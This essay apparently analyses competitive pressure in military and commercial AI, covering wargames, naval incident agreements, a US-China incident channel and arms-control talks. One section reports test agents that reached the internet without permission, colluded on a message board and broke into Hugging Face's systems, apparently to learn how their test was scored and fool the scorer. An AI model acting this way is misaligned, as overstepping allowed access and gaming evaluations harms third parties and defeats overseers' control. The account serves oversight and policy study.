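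Wargames are better at revealing patterns that developers should look for, such as aggression under a deadline, and at testing whether a safeguard works. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's game. A careful buyer could easily remove some of the danger, but a military working to Hegseth's 30-day deadline might not check whether the same interventions still work. These studies show at most what could go wrong, since nobody in them skipped a safeguard because of a rival and no one was hurt.

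Some governments may see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who found that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because people have less control over whether to carry it out. A state could therefore automate its response to frighten a rival, not because its officers were too slow. Testing would not remove that danger, because the system would be working as designed if it launched.

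### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused harm outside a simulation. The company was testing how well two models could find and use software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, and the other was an internal research model trained to be highly persistent and to work in teams. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

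Some of the agents had impossible tasks, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended. These agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer.

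In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level control across several parts. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets, and downloaded four private collections of code and a limited amount of internal data. They changed some of the company's source code, but the change never reached a product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

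OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. They reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after an alarm about other activity. For most of that period there was effectively no human on the loop, because nobody was watching the agents and so nobody could stop them.

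### Would a more careful company have prevented it?

The first escape might well have happened to a careful developer. The agents used flaws that the maker of a commercial product didn't know about, and giving them impossible tasks was an honest mistake. Turning off safeguards was part of the test, since a company can't tell how dangerous a model is if a filter blocks what the model attempts. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

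The later failures are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the agents' activity, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July heavy use by the agents knocked out a shared software service, and the next day staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it.

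OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board and internet access a day later. The company says that the leaders in charge of handling incidents had not grasped the importance of the messages, and that with hindsight some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of these signals.

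OpenAI's decision to resume testing within two days looks hasty. Competition could explain it, since a company racing its rivals has an obvious reason not to leave its tests idle. Poor communication between teams would also explain it, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals. METR's investigation can't settle the question because it left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the attack. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records.

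Competition may have contributed less directly, through the qualities companies want in an agent. Customers will pay for one that keeps working on a hard task. OpenAI's technical report calls persistence valuable but says it can amplify misalignment, and the most persistent model did most of the damage here. Anthropic's agents also took unauthorised actions in tests that summer. The two rivals' similar failures could come from the same competitive pressure, or from using similar methods to build similar technology.

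METR has since called for investigators to have enough access to trace such behaviour to its causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. To learn whether competition was to blame, they would also need to know who decided to restart the tests on 7 July, and what harm that person thought a longer delay would do.

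## What could reduce the pressure?

Each pressure needs its own remedy. A hotline can calm a government that fears a surprise attack, but it won't restrain one that wants permanent superiority, or help a power company whose staff no longer know how to run the grid by hand. Some remedies also depend much more than others on a rival's cooperation.

The usual proposal for reducing fear is confidence-building measures, which lower suspicion through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because countries are still working out how they want to use it. Confidence-building measures can start sooner, since a government can agree to warn its neighbours about a military exercise before deciding which weapons it wants.

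### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range. Crews aimed guns at the other side's ships or cut across their bows, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A captain who saw a missile launcher turn towards his ship had to guess whether the other crew was taunting him or starting a war.

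The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It left both navies as large as before, but set rules for how they behaved:

- Ships keep out of each other's formations and signal what they are about to do when they manoeuvre nearby.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
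- Naval attachés exchange reports of incidents, and officers from both navies meet every year to discuss them.

Serious incidents reportedly fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. Relations between the superpowers improved for part of that time, which could explain some of the drop. But the agreement survived even though relations were very bad again by the early 1980s.

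The agreement required little of either navy, and both risked losing ships and sailors without it. Captains could see for themselves, without inspections, whether the other side was obeying. Horowitz and Scharre have suggested a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. It could, for example, limit how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship, and a captain could check that with radar without knowing anything about the boat's software. Such rules would do less to stop a drone from attacking the wrong target, because the mistake becomes visible only when the drone attacks.

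### What a warning is worth

Suppose a government sees its rival launch a large drone swarm near the coast, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this is an attack. The rival announces 90 per cent of its exercises in advance. It might also announce an attack as an exercise, to gain surprise. The government can use Bayes' rule to update its estimate (the figures are invented):

| How often an attacker would send a false notice | Chance of attack if notice came | Chance of attack if no notice came |
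|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 60% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, a notice cuts the estimate by almost two-thirds. In the last row, it doesn't change the estimate, because attackers send notices as often as everyone else. The first row also shows that if an officer forgets to send a notice, a harmless exercise looks far more threatening than it would have if the two countries had never agreed to send them.

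An incident channel does a similar job after something has gone wrong. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing has to decide whether it is under attack. A quick message from Washington, saying that the agent escaped from a test and that the company has stopped it, makes a deliberate attack seem less likely. But Washington can send that message only after it learns what happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing during those nine days.

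Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

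A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The victim would want evidence, such as records of what the agent did, but these records might reveal how the company's models work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

Shared test standards would address the fear that a rival is skipping tests. If two rival armies knew that any new drone had to pass the same six-month trial, neither would worry that the other could field a tested one in six weeks. If the contest is a stag hunt, seeing even part of a rival's testing could be enough to make a government careful.

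Better tests might also lead armies to field more weapons, because of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. A standard that helps two hostile armies trust their drones would therefore do the most good alongside rules on when to use the drones.

### Can a leading country reassure its rivals?

A country close to dominance has the harder task of convincing its rivals how it will behave once nobody can stop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do if other countries feared that powerful AI would let it destroy them as independent states, which the paper calls "trampling". Restraint means deciding not to threaten a rival's survival despite having the power to do so. Patell and Guest recommend that the United States consider restraint in its own interest, since a rival that expects to survive has less reason to attack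 first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would instead rely on the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from achieving dominance.

Patell and Guest describe two ways to make such a promise believable. One is a costly signal, in which a country accepts a loss now or agrees to one if it later breaks its word. The other is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes trampling very difficult or impossible.

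The most familiar costly signal is a public promise. A president could vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage America's reputation. Two problems make this less convincing than usual:

- **Power shift.** The penalty has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise after it had become far stronger. Suppose Washington agreed to forfeit $500 billion if it broke its word. That might deter it today, but not if AI had made its economy ten times larger.
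- **Type shift.** The people in charge can change, and so can their aims. China might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to anyone.

American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation.

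Patell and Guest accept that these problems may be too great if China is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, but they think real governments will be less sure. Suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that America would gain such an advantage and misuse it. If the advantage were certain, China would hold back only if it put the chance of misuse below 10 per cent. But suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that America would get it if so. The chance of America having it is then 20 per cent, and China would hold back as long as it put the chance of misuse below 50 per cent. A fairly weak signal that America would not misuse its advantage might then be enough.

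The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when, as Patell and Guest point out, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union could still retaliate then, so it did not have to rely on American goodwill.

The audience for these signals may also not distinguish between the US government and American technology companies. Chinese military researchers treated the AI company DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. A chief executive who hopes for an "eternal 1991" can therefore undo some of what a diplomat achieves. Dropping such language is easy, so it is a weak signal, but a government that keeps announcing its pursuit of "global AI dominance" will have more trouble getting others to believe any stronger signal.

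### Inspecting software

Some of the options Patell and Guest list would involve the AI itself, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specification for how a model should behave. China could read the specification, but would still have to find out whether the model followed it and whether the Pentagon was secretly using a different model.

Nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different set of warheads. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Experts from either country could check the result against an objective standard. No equivalent exists for AI. Researchers are learning to trace how a model reaches its outputs, but their methods can't yet produce evidence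 that the whole field would accept.

The findings of even a perfect inspection could soon be out of date, because an army could show inspectors a drone that waits for an operator's approval, then install different software the next day. The army would also have good reason to refuse the inspection, since an enemy who studies targeting software can learn how to fool it.

Agreements are most credible when they cover equipment or conduct that the other side can see. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for communicating with an operator, which anyone could have seen before launch. A rule that every attack drone must carry a working radio link would be fairly easy to check, although it would not prove that an operator was monitoring the link or that the drone would respond to commands.

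### Keeping the manual controls

Countries can address dependence on infrastructure without an agreement with China or anyone else. A utility can keep practising manual operation, introduce AI gradually and make sure it can disconnect the AI. If these precautions also make the grid harder to cripple, they limit the damage a hacking group such as Volt Typhoon could do, which also reduces some of the fear.

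The main benefit of adopting an AI system gradually is that it stays easier to withdraw for longer, because regions that have not installed it still have staff who can work without it. A trial in one region will probably miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault shows up on average once in 100 years of operation in a region. If a country installs the system in one region out of ten, the chance of seeing the fault within five years is about 5 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent if it installs the system in all ten at once.

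Operators also need to practice disconnecting the AI. An off switch is of little use if they have never used it and don't know what else it will shut down. A regulator could require them to run the plant without AI for a day every few months, outside periods of peak demand. A small utility would need public money for the extra staff.

Armed forces have even more reason to keep a fallback, since an enemy will try to break whatever they rely on. But drills without AI take time away from drills that use it, and Hegseth's January memo put funding at risk only for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

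### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China have talked about the dangers of AI since 2023. They sent delegations to Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

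That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This probably changed little in American practice, because the US had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human in the loop for such decisions. Each government may still have learned something about the other's intentions.

The incoming Trump administration did not seem interested in continuing the talks, according to Sullivan. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. This reversal fits Kritski and Almeida's hope that fear of the technology might counteract fear of the rival. It also illustrates the type-shift problem, since American policy on the talks changed twice in under two years.

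In late September the United States and China agreed on what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency). He was talking about general-purpose models, not weapons.

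Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

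Under the narrower version, a general who orders a swarm to attack a city has satisfied the rule, even if the drones choose every target themselves. An attack by half a dozen drones might not count as "major". No written statement from the meeting includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

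The Trump administration tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the week of the summit, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Such competition doesn't make the understanding worthless, since American and Soviet leaders also kept building missiles while their navies followed the rules at sea. But unlike a navy captain in 1973, a drone commander in 2026 doesn't know exactly what he is not supposed to do.

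### Two more years of talks

Other countries have tried to agree on rules for everyone. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on its responsible use. China and the United States did not sign, although the United States had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. The forum therefore lost its most important supporter just as Hegseth was telling the Pentagon to move faster.

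United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), a group of government experts had reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement before the treaty's review conference in November, but not on whether it should be binding.

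Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

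Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, criticized the "watered-down mandate" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Both have a point, because the conference kept a binding treaty possible but gave no government a reason to change what it builds before 2028. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so the argument is about whether to add specific prohibitions. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest.

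All 128 parties have to agree, so any one of them can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they drew up the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In October, 163 states in a UN committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, so many states would take part, though the countries most likely to build the weapons would probably stay away.

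### A defence bill and a voluntary accord

Congress can restrain the Pentagon without waiting for Russia. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

- make the existing reviews of autonomous weapons a legal requirement;
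- require ways for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control;
- require records of which targets a system selected and why;
- create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Putting the reviews into law matters more than it seems, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute. The database would help with rare faults, since one service could learn from another's near miss before anyone died, as airlines do.

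The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It would give the central test office more work, although the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The Republican majority accepted the text, which largely followed a Democratic bill, so writing safeguards into law has some support in both parties.

The defence bill is not law yet. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, mainly because Congress could not agree on how much to spend. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and have promised to scrutinise the Pentagon closely. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill.

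The main new measure for AI companies is a voluntary White House accord that nobody can enforce in court. The AP reported that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, and that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditors could still reduce the pressure between companies, but only if they share their findings, at least with the other signatories. A developer that knows its rivals are taking precautions loses less by taking its own. The accord doesn't cover the Pentagon's own weapons.

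### What if the other side cheats?

A common objection to all of these agreements is that they restrain only the countries that comply. If America waits for a human to approve each attack and China secretly doesn't, America may lose. Ferguson rejects mutual restraint in military AI for this reason.

History strongly supports this objection. In 1972, the same year as the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded a huge biological weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and the work took place in laboratories that looked like civilian ones. The naval agreement covered conduct in the open sea, where each side could watch the other. A promise not to give a drone certain software is much more like the biological weapons treaty.

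The mine ban shows how fear can undo a rule even when nobody cheats. Its members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and most of the world's trade in them stopped. For more than a decade, the ban changed what Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania kept in their arsenals. But Russia never joined, and after it invaded Ukraine, all five decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared it would weaken their defences.

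Still, an agreement can be worth having even if a country sometimes breaks it. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to sail there. The two navies kept using their 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, and the bumping did not lead to shooting. Some rules, such as those on testing, also benefit whoever follows them. A government needs a rival's promise only for precautions that reduce military performance. For those, it has to weigh the risk that the rival cheats against the risk that both sides field fast, badly tested weapons.

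The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a more hopeful precedent. Governments agreed to it before armies had fielded such weapons widely, and no army has made them a normal part of its arsenal since. But armies lost little by giving up the lasers, because soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous guidance would be harder to give up because it is already so useful in Ukraine.

None of the AI measures of 2026 has a comparable record. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced using the incident channel, and no country has publicly cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of the Spanish declaration, the Geneva talks or the Shenzhen understanding. It may be too early to expect that. The first useful evidence could come from an accident, if an American or Chinese AI agent broke into the other country's systems and the two governments had to decide whether to believe each other.
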